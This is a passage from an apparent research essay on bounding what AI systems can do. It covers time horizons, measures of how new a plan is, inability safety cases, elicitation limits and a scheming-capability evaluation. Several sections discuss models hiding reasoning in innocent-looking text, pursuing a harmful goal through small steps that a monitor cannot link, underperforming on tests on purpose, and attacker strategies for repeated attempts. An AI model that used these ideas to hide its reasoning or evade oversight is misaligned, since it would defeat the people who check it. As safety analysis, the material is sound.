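Repeated attempts provide evidence about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant within each task, and tasks of every length vary in difficulty in the same way, the length at which a system has an even chance of succeeding in all of four attempts should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. If the assumption about difficulty holds, the risk of failure rises during a task, which would help anyone hoping to set a limit.

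The argument also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could check every step. When the task had twice as many steps, the models' average accuracy on the first steps, which it shared with the shorter version, fell every time. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists that the bigger task put in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, but someone who wanted the system to succeed might recover some of the lost accuracy by splitting the task or shortening the prompt.

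### Working time and planning

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not measure planning. Suppose an engineer has to move a large program to a new version of a library, which causes a thousand small errors. Each takes about three minutes to fix, and each fix lets the program run as far as the next error. The job takes 50 hours, and its goal depth is high because the engineer has to reach a thousand sub-goals in sequence. But the engineer never has to look beyond the current error message. A heuristic bundle with a good rule for each type of error could complete the job without ever comparing two plans.

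Now suppose a security researcher spends 50 hours looking for a flaw that takes a single command to exploit. The finished plan has one step and a goal depth of one. Both tasks have the same length on METR's scale, although the first needs persistence and the second needs an unusual idea.

METR excludes the simplest kind of long but shallow work. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. This rule wouldn't exclude the engineer's job, and METR's own example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

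METR notes that AI agents also take fewer actions than people, since they often write in one go a program that a person would build up gradually. The human time depends on how much the person already knows. METR's testers come to each task with little background, like a new employee, and someone who already knew the program would need less time.

Limiting a system's time horizon doesn't limit the length of the plans it can produce. GPT-5 had time horizons of 138 and 214 minutes on METR's two task suites, but it also produced the 1,729-step lift plan that Corrêa and colleagues reported.

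### Horizons without written reasoning

METR lets models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), and use it as they work. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much models can do without it. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Their prompts and output formats made the models answer without writing out any reasoning first. To find how long the tasks take people, they used existing data and small trials of their own, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest.

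GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubles every 437 days. If the trend in human time continues, models will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030.

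This growth is much slower than that of METR's horizons. Ward and colleagues explain that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning. That is encouraging for people who monitor models by reading what the models write.

However, Ward and colleagues call their result a lower bound. Models trained to reason before answering may do unusually badly when they have to answer at once, so better elicitation could raise the figure. A model could also learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent. We should therefore assume a model can do at least three minutes' worth of work unobserved, but limiting its competence requires an upper bound. Opaque serial depth provides one, but it can't be converted into minutes of human thought.

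Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for complicated long-term scheming. That seems right if the model has to work out the whole plan at once. But the engineer in the library example finishes 50 hours of work without needing more than three minutes for any one decision. A system with suitable learned rules might pursue a harmful goal in the same way. A monitor could read each action but would find no written plan connecting them.

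### What a horizon can contribute to an upper limit

A horizon best supports an upper limit when the test includes tasks well beyond the system's ability. METR estimates GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes, and METR's test suite includes tasks more than a hundred times as long. Evaluators can observe such a system failing at long tasks instead of extrapolating.

METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more can only loosely limit the share of such tasks a system can complete. If they were a random sample and the system failed them all, the upper bound on that share would still be about 9%, at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 tasks, again with no successes. Timing four people on each task, at eight hours per attempt, would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the system fails could avoid most of that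 work by accepting rough estimates of the human times, but the bound would then apply to tasks of roughly eight hours, with that length perhaps wrong by a factor of four.

The test tasks also have to resemble the harmful work the developer wants to limit. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a short horizon in software would not show that a system is weak at persuasion or laboratory planning. To limit either of those, a developer would need a separate set of tasks and measurements of how long people take on each task.

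METR's measurements are more useful for deciding how long to rely on an established limit. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold margin between the horizon of a developer's best model and the dangerous task length lasts about a year. Underestimating the horizon by a factor of 2.3 would shorten that by about four months, and a range of task lengths over which difficulty doesn't increase could eliminate the margin at once.

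## How new a plan is

An exploit that takes a single command can still depend on an unusual idea, so a developer might want to limit how new a system's plans are as well as how long they are. "New" can mean at least three things. A plan may be absent from the system's training data, it may be unknown to people, or it may be hard to reach from simple features of the problem, meaning that a solver has to keep track of several facts together to find it.

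A plan can be new in one of these senses and old in another. Live in the Future (2026) describes a case from October 2025. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of those problems, replied that the model had only found solutions in the published literature. The solutions were new only to people who thought the problems were still open.

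### Distance from the training data

An evaluator who has the training data can cut a plan into pieces and count how many never occur in the data. Suppose the data contains two delivery plans, "load, drive, unload" and "drive, refuel, drive", and the system produces "load, drive, refuel, drive, unload". All four pairs of neighbouring steps in the new plan occur in the data. Two of its three triples are new, and so is the whole plan. The plan is therefore 0%, 67% or 100% new, depending on the size of the pieces.

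Counting pieces also makes an old plan look new when only its wording has changed, as in the renamed planning tasks. A better measure would compare what the plans do, but someone would have to decide which differences matter.

The same difficulty arises in biology. Samuel King and colleagues used a language model trained on genetic sequences to design bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and described the results as novel. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) disagrees, using an analogy to poetry. Suppose a model were trained on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asked for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross, starting with the *Rime*'s first line. Even if the result differed from the original in many words, eukaryote would say only that the model knows the *Rime*.

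### Bits of optimization

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from 2008. It requires a list of the possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

If only one outcome in 2^20 (about a million) is as good as the one achieved, the score is 20 bits. Someone who tries about a million options at random and keeps the best can expect to score roughly 20 bits.

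This score depends only on how good the result is, so a new plan scores no higher than an old one that achieves the same result. A safe with a six-digit code has a million combinations, so opening it scores 19.9 bits. A thief gets that score whether they try every code, work it out from the owner's habits, or read it off a note stuck to the door. Entering a wrong code that nobody has ever tried scores zero, because the safe stays shut and no possible outcome is worse.

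The score also depends on what the result is compared with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution over what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. An evaluator could instead use what a competent specialist would do as the default. A plan that only one specialist in 1,024 would match then scores 10 bits, which comes closer to measuring how new the plan is to people. However, estimating such a small share would take thousands of specialists, and a well-executed version of a familiar plan would still score highly. One participant in the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* thinks Yudkowsky's measure has little practical use.

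### The width of a problem

The classical planning researchers Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner introduced a measure of the third kind of novelty in 2012. It uses atoms, the basic facts that can be true in a problem, such as "the truck is in York". A search program explores the states one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of atoms that are all true in it but were not all true together in any state reached earlier, so a lower number means a more novel state. A program called IW(k) discards every state whose number is above k. A problem's width is roughly the smallest k that still lets the program find a shortest plan.

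In the earlier problem of trucking a parcel from Leeds to York, IW(1) first tries both possible actions. Loading makes "parcel in truck" true for the first time, and driving does the same for "truck in York", so it keeps both states. Next it drives the loaded truck to York. Both facts are now true, but each was already true in an earlier state, so IW(1) discards this state and never delivers the parcel. IW(2) keeps the state because the two facts have never been true together. It can then deliver the parcel by unloading it, so the problem has width 2.

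A low width greatly reduces the work of searching. With one truck, 20 cities and ten parcels, there are about 3 × 10^14 states but only 230 atoms, which form 26,335 pairs. IW(2) keeps at most one state per pair, so it can find the shortest way to deliver any one parcel while keeping fewer than 27,000 states. In general, according to *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), the work IW(k) does grows in proportion to the number of atoms raised to the power k.

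Most planning problems that researchers use as tests are narrow when they have only one goal. Lipovetzky and Geffner took every domain from the planning competitions up to 2012 and split the goals into single facts, which gave 37,921 problems. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) describes their finding that k = 2 is enough for a wide variety of them.

*Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (2021) defines width without mentioning a solver, so width is a property of the problem. It is the size of the largest set in a chain of sets of facts leading from the start to the goal, with the chain chosen to keep that size as small as possible. Here the chain is "parcel in truck", then "parcel in truck and truck in York", then "parcel in York". The largest set contains two facts, so the width is 2, even if the system that solves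 the problem is a lookup table that already contains "load, drive, unload". An evaluator can therefore group test problems by width and measure any system's success rate on each group without knowing how the system works.

The width depends on the choice of atoms. If we add an atom meaning "the truck is in York with the parcel aboard", IW(1) keeps the state it previously discarded, and the width drops to 1. Training may have a similar effect on a neural network. Once the network has learned to recognize a useful combination of facts, it can treat the combination as one fact, so a problem that has a high width with the evaluator's atoms may be easy for that network. Also, nobody has a list of atoms for a goal such as breaking into a company's computer systems.

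### Allowing for what a system already knew

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test score means little unless one knows what the system started with, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce almost any level of skill on a fixed task. His proposed measure takes the difficulty of getting from the training tasks to the test tasks and divides it by how much built-in knowledge and practice the system had.

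Generalization difficulty is a ratio of program lengths. Suppose the shortest program that solves the test tasks is 1,000 bits long, or 200 bits if it can reuse the shortest program that solves the training tasks. The generalization difficulty is then 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the training solution already solves the test tasks, the difficulty is zero. For each task, the credit is roughly this difficulty divided by the sum of the system's relevant prior knowledge and experience. A system that needed four times as much of both to reach the same skill gets a quarter of the credit.

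No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so evaluators have to approximate it. A more serious problem for a competence limit is that Chollet wanted to measure efficiency. A model that learned to write exploits from a million examples would score low, but its exploits would work just as well. The generalization difficulty is more useful here than the final score because it describes how far a test is from what the system practised.

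### A disproof that was clearly new to people

None of these formulas measures whether people already know a plan. The best evidence that they don't is usually that many experts looked for an answer and didn't find one, as with the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that a polytope with n sides in d dimensions never has a diameter greater than n − d. A cube has 6 sides in 3 dimensions, and its diameter is exactly 3. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a polytope whose diameter is about 5% above this limit.

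Mathematicians then concentrated on a weaker version, which says that some polynomial in n and d always exceeds the diameter. Gil Kalai, who had proved an upper bound of n^(2 + log d) with Daniel Kleitman, ran an open online collaboration called Polymath3 in 2010 to try to settle it. The collaboration found neither a proof nor a disproof. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers thought the conjecture true, others thought it false, and most would not have bet either way.

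On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof by one of its AI models, which constructed polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial. The result holds even if each step may cross a face of the polytope instead of following an edge, as long as the dimension of the face grows slowly enough. The simplex method, a standard way to solve optimization problems, therefore can't always finish in polynomial time if it has to move from corner to corner. Huiberts expects little practical effect, since real versions of the method are more complicated. Huiberts also passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

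The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Huiberts accepted the result on that basis without reading the proof. Lean can't check whether the idea is new, but the people best placed to know had been trying to answer the question themselves. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture on the same day. That conjecture was the subject of Kalai's other collaborative project, Polymath10.

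The answer alone was not very surprising, since an expert who gave the conjecture even odds would gain only one bit of information from learning that it is false. But people did not have the construction. The training data must have lacked the complete construction too, unless an unpublished version had leaked into it. It may still have contained every technique the construction uses.

The difficulty of reaching the disproof is harder to judge. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human steering. An evaluator would need all three to revise a competence limit using this result, because a limit applies only to stated resources.

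### A disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a biological discovery that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One system, which Anthropic named ART, comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what ART does.

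Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes, which they nicknamed "jumbotrons", for four years without publishing their findings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, reports that the team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with it. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, and worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

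Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) recounts that Mestre later told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible that people had contributed much more prior knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its announcement acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to Anthropic's technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but in the later analysis the report's authors gave the directions and Claude wrote and ran the code.

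Both sides could be right about what they know first-hand. Claude may have found the repeats without help from Mestre's files, in which case the discovery was absent from its training data but already known to a laboratory in Copenhagen. Outsiders can't confirm this, since Mestre's drafts are unpublished and Anthropic's training data is private. An independent examiner with access to both could at least compare the dates and search the data for the drafts.

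Yudkowsky's measure can't establish how new a plan is either. Choosing 20 systems from 200,000 enzymes is about 13 bits of selection by the agents' own ranking, and the figure would be the same if textbooks already described ART.

The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, also describes how Claude noticed ART. It explains that conventional software sorts sequences by features its designers chose beforehand, so "novelty in such pipelines is prescribed in advance". Claude instead looked at the DNA directly and recognized an unusual pattern. The report traces this to specific signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. A heuristic bundle could easily do this, since it took only a fairly simple learned detector, applied to a very large collection of data, to pick out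 something that Anthropic's scientists considered new.

### Familiar steps in a new order

Much of what looks original combines familiar steps. One example is OpenAI's disproof, earlier in 2026, of a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematicians who examined the proof were struck by the AI's patience and focus. Most experts had tried to prove the conjecture, and the few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to follow such a tedious path without any hint of success.

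Commenting on another OpenAI proof, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he expects language models to keep finding "easy" solutions to supposedly "hard" problems, partly because people stop working on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. A problem can therefore stay unsolved for decades even if its solution isn't especially hard to find. Scientific American reports that the prompt for that proof told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

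A new combination of familiar steps should count as a new plan under a competence limit. Every proof in Lean consists of applications of a small set of rules, so the claim that a system "only recombines familiar steps" doesn't exclude any proof. With 100 familiar actions, there are 10^20 different sequences of ten. For the claim to restrict anything, a developer would have to say how large the familiar pieces are and how many the system can join.

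How hard it is to join the pieces depends on whether the solver can tell that it is making progress. Delivering ten parcels takes a long plan, and the width of a combined goal like this often grows with the size of the problem. But a planner can deliver the parcels one at a time, and each delivery has width 2. *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* describes a method that does this by repeatedly looking for the nearest state with fewer unmet goals. The method fails when a single goal is too wide, or when the solver can't achieve the goals one by one without undoing earlier ones. The unit-distance disproof seems closer to those cases, since a solver had to do a lot of work before anything suggested that the route was right.

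### Whether anyone can cap novelty in advance

A developer could block any output that lies too far from the training data. A strict filter that judged whole outputs would stop useful work, because the five-step delivery plan is 100% new as a whole, as are most long pieces of ordinary writing. A filter that judged only small pieces would let nearly every recombination through. Neither would stop a harmful plan that people already know.

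Width is easier to use in advance. An evaluator can generate problems of width 1, 2, 3 and so on, and measure where a system's success rate drops. This gives a limit of the system's competence, but only for problems with an agreed list of atoms.

Evaluators can use a collection of open problems to test whether a system finds things that are new to people. If it solves none, they have some evidence that it rarely finds what experts can't. But mathematicians' failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that the next model will fail too, and a collection made up of Kalai's two projects would have gone from entirely unsolved to entirely solved in one day. Evaluators also have to remove solved problems, so each success makes the collection less useful for testing later systems.

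Evaluators could instead train a model only on material from before a certain date and see how many later discoveries it makes. They would know the answers, so they could grade the results quickly and give partial credit. The test requires a separate training run, and any later material left in the data would spoil it. It would also measure the model trained for the test rather than the developer's actual model, which was also trained on later material.

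## From failed tests to a claim of inability

In an inability argument, developers claim that a system can't do certain dangerous things, citing its failure to do them when testers asked. They make this argument more often than they try to cap how new a system's plans are, which they seldom do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version that divides the claim into several capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them.

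The argument has three premises: causing the harm requires some capability C, a set of tests serves as a proxy for C, and the system fails those tests even though the testers worked hard to make it succeed. The conclusion is that the system cannot cause the harm.

An argument that depends on several premises is open to doubt about each one. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of four premises: that the harm requires C, that the tests measure C, that the testers saw the system's best performance, and that the failures they saw reflect a low success rate. If the doubts are unrelated, the developer should be about 66% sure that all four premises hold. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the figure could be from 60% to 90%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined an inability argument about cyber misuse and found that confidence in the argument was hard to quantify.

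### A template for cyberattacks

The most detailed public version of the argument is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear plants and railways already use them. The paper sets out how a developer could argue that a model doesn't significantly increase the risk of cyberattacks.

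The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template states this threshold in words, on the grounds that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Each risk model below that claim specifies an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one example, the system lets a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

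Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks for each risk model, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The AI system may attempt these alone, with a person overseeing it, or as an assistant to people in an experiment. The claim of inability ultimately rests on a result that someone can check, for example that the AI system scored no higher than the apprentice.

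Two kinds of inference connect these levels. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each risk model, and works only if the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces "the system is poor at finding vulnerabilities" with "the system fails this set of exercises", and works only if the exercises and test conditions represent real attacks. The template requires the developer to state and defend both assumptions. It also records "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

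To avoid testing every conceivable attack, Goemans and colleagues concentrate on the easiest ones that could do unacceptable harm. A system that can't carry out those probably can't carry out harder ones. That inference is reasonable for people, but the same tasks aren't always easy for AI systems. The models METR tests, for example, sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few minutes and complete others that take hours. A developer therefore needs evidence that the attacks it calls easiest are the easiest for the model.

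The template treats new kinds of attack separately, since nobody can list them beforehand. For these, the developer promises to monitor for new threats after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and respond effectively. That may be the best available plan, but the tests support a claim of inability only for known types of attack.

The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says the argument suits systems with low enough capabilities. It recommends less confidence in the argument as scores approach the danger threshold, because small doubts about the tests and the threshold then begin to matter.

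Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company. Two years earlier, according to the institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. A developer couldn't use the 2024 template to argue that Mythos Preview is incapable of multi-step attacks, and would have to argue instead that safeguards or good behaviour prevent the harm.

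### What a run of failures can establish

If a system succeeds at rate p, its chance of failing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't rule out 1%, and at that rate a million attempts would produce 10,000 successes. Lowering the bound to one success in a million attempts would take about three million trials, all of them failures. Few tests of realistic attacks could be run that many times.

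Testing an attack in stages needs fewer trials. Suppose an attack has four stages, and testers start the system at each stage in turn, having completed the earlier ones themselves. If the system fails all 60 trials at every stage, the 95% upper bound on its success rate at each stage is just under 5%. Multiplying the four bounds gives an upper bound for the whole attack of about six successes in a million, from only 240 trials. The confidence that all four bounds hold is lower than 95%, but at least 80%. The multiplication is valid only if the testers' starting points resemble the ones a real attack would reach, and if no shortcut skips a stage, as an unusual solution might.

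The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Three hundred trials might consist of 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. In METR's data, systems usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, so repeating a task adds much less information than trying a new one. If this held for every task, the testers would have only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the system can do would then be 26% instead of 1%.

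### Repeated attempts and cheap checkers

If attempts are independent, a 5% success rate makes at least one success in a hundred almost certain. Real attempts are not independent, because they share a target and a model. If the model lacks a fact it needs for one network, it may fail there a hundred times for the same reason. Whether those failures protect anyone depends on whether the attacker can switch targets. In each row below, the model's average success rate on a first attempt is 5%.

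| How success varies between targets | 100 attempts on one random target | One attempt on each of 100 random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Every target falls 5% of the time | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| One target in ten falls half the time, the rest never | 10% | 99.4% |
| One target in twenty always falls, the rest never | 5% | 99.4% |

An attacker set on one particular bank may gain little from repeated attempts, but one who will take money from any company gets the full benefit of repetition, even if the model's results never vary on a given target. A competence limit should therefore specify how many targets an attacker can choose from as well as how many attempts it allows.

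A failed attempt can also make later attempts on the same target more likely to succeed, because a person or a program can read the error message and change the next attempt. The formula for independent attempts would then understate the danger.

None of this helps an attacker who can't tell which attempt worked. Suppose a model writes 100 designs and about five would work. Someone who picks one blindly still has a 5% chance of getting a working design. If a quick check accepts every working design and wrongly accepts 10% of the others, an accepted design works 34% of the time. If the check wrongly accepts only 1% of the others, an accepted design works 84% of the time.

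An attacker can usually check a software attack almost perfectly, by seeing whether it gets into the system. A plan that takes months and a laboratory to try has no such check, so the model's average success rate is a better guide to the danger. Evaluators could therefore set different limits for different kinds of harm. They should be careful about assuming that such plans will stay hard to check, since a good simulation or a second model might make checking much easier.

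Failed attempts may also alert defenders. If defenders notice a fifth of them and lock the attacker out the first time they do, an attacker with a 5% success rate per attempt has only a 21% chance of ever getting in. This protection depends on the defenders, so a developer who relies on it is making a claim about other people's security as well as about the model.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

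All these calculations take the test set-up as given. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that attempts to show inability fail because of this assumption. A system that fails a test might have passed with better prompts, tools or training, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best ones. Test results can therefore give a lower bound on a system's ability but not an upper bound.

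Their main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. In a more recent case, scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low until testers changed two settings.

Even without better tools, a model that has most of the skills an attack requires might pick up the missing one from material in its prompt. Testers may also fail to think of the right threat. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data could notice biological dangers that people overlook.

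They accept that results on a test set predict performance on other questions from the same set under the same conditions, so 300 failures do put a bound on that performance. But they deny that the bound still applies when someone else runs the model differently. A competence limit partly addresses this objection by stating the resources it allows, but a burglar doesn't have to stay within them. The limit is useful only if the developer can hold users to those resources or has tested the model with more than users could bring to bear.

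#### Further training

Testers can train a copy of the model specifically for the dangerous task, or remove the training that makes it refuse. If this copy still fails, ordinary users probably can't get the original model to do the task either. Barnett and Thiergart say this approach might work where people have examples to train on, such as known software vulnerabilities, but breaks down for superhuman abilities because "We can't train on examples we don't have."

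That claim is too strong when a program can check whether the model succeeded. Developers can reward a model for working exploits without showing it any, just as Belcamino and colleagues rewarded their small model for valid plans. But this works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Their model also failed in every domain it wasn't trained on, so failure after further training doesn't show that different training would have failed.

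Researchers can test how well further training recovers a hidden ability by hiding one themselves. They choose a skill they know a model has, train the model to show it only when given a password, and measure how much training without the password it takes to bring the skill back. Even a full recovery wouldn't show that an evaluator could establish what a new model is unable to do, because the evaluator, unlike these researchers, doesn't know what is hidden and can't tell when all of it has been recovered.

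Adjusting a network's weights or activations can also bring out hidden ability, without retraining. The Sokoban and chess networks both improved when researchers who had studied their internals made such adjustments. An evaluator who ran only behavioural tests would have had no reason to try them.

A low score may also mean that the model underperformed on purpose, which none of the calculations above allows for.

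#### Safety margins

A developer can set its threshold well below the dangerous level, so that some under-elicitation does no harm. The Naptime result suggests roughly how large the margin might have to be. Going from 5% to 71% multiplies the odds of success by about 47. If a later improvement multiplied the odds by the same amount, a model that scores 1% would score 32%. A model that scores 0.1% would reach 4.4%, which is still enough for an attacker who can easily check attempts and has many targets.

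These figures are only illustrative, because the next improvement may not multiply the odds by the same factor. A model that can't take the first step of an attack may gain nothing from better tools. Margins are most convincing for systems that fail much easier tasks of the same kind and make no partial progress on the dangerous one.

#### Stronger testers than attackers

Testers don't have to find the best possible set-up if they can reliably do better than the people they worry about. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse. Testers can have access to versions of the model without safety training and can train them further, while users get only a filtered service. The testers should outperform amateurs, though perhaps not the intelligence service of a large state.

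The advantage disappears if somebody publishes or steals the model's weights, because an attacker can then do everything the testers did, for longer. An inability argument that relies on testers' extra access therefore also depends on keeping the weights secure. *Safety case template for frontier AI* says that safety cases for open models have to look further ahead, because developers can't effectively withdraw those models.

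Autonomous systems are the hardest case for this reply because the opponent is then the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the model may be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at eliciting them. That is possible, but the argument is weaker for a model that has to work through the same tools and prompts as in the tests, because it can't give itself every advantage a tester might have missed. A model that can write its own software, as GPT-6 Astra did when it built planners for unfamiliar games, can give itself many of those advantages.

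Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes that regulators require developers to identify and justify every assumption behind such tests. Development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable dangers or if a developer can't adequately justify the assumptions. This would at least shift the argument from the test scores to how they relate to harm, where most of the uncertainty is.

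### How Google DeepMind uses the argument

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns the inability argument into a rule. It defines levels of dangerous capability in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research. "Critical" levels mark a risk of severe harm, and the newer "tracked" levels a risk of significant but less severe harm. If a model reaches none of these levels, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

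If a model does reach a level, the developer needs a different argument. It may show that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls a control argument. Or it may argue that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, which the template calls trustworthiness. The framework allows for both. For a critical level, the company also prepares a safety case before external deployment.

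The framework builds in a margin through "alert thresholds", which should warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. That is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but an outsider would want to see the evidence each time, because moving the threshold whenever a model crosses it would remove the margin.

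For AI research, Google DeepMind has an unusual answer to under-elicitation. It doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into using its models for this purpose than it does, so it can look at how much the models have sped up its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

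Months of real use by motivated experts are better evidence than a short test. But real use reveals a capability only after the company has begun to benefit from it, and the approach doesn't work for cyberattacks or weapons, because nobody wants the developer to attempt real attacks to find out what the system can do.

#### The instrumental reasoning levels

Instrumental reasoning means working out which intermediate steps would serve a goal, such as avoiding an inspection to finish a forbidden task. This is close to what people fear from planners, and Google DeepMind included two critical levels for it in version 2.0 of the framework, in February 2025. A model reached the first level when it could undermine human control if nobody added safeguards, and the second when the initial safeguard would no longer be enough.

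Google DeepMind (2025) called this approach exploratory when it released version 3.0 that September, and added protocols for misaligned models that could accelerate AI research. In November, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still used the word "exploratory" for misalignment.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a single tracked level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when its instrumental reasoning lets it discover and use details of its situation, and get around basic oversight, to the point that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Under this wording, the company applies extra checks if it can't show that a model is unable to undermine control, even if it hasn't shown that the model could.

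The definition also limits competence rather than mechanism. A model could reach the level through a general search over plans or through learned habits of avoiding inspection, and the framework would treat both the same way.

### DeepMind's case that its models could not scheme

Scheming means covertly pursuing an objective that the developers don't share. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the models they tested in 2025 could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if the models tried.

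The argument has two premises. The first is that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both basic situational awareness and stealth comparable to that of roughly the top 5% of people. The second is that the tested models don't have both. On this argument, the developer can show that a model is safe by showing that it lacks either one.

Five tests measure stealth and eleven measure situational awareness. The case for inability holds for a model and its immediate successors if the model passes fewer than four stealth tests or fewer than nine awareness tests. Seven models took the tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. None passed more than two stealth tests or three awareness tests, so all seven met both conditions. Lowering the pass mark for awareness from a 20% success rate to 10% would have raised the highest awareness total only from three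 to four.

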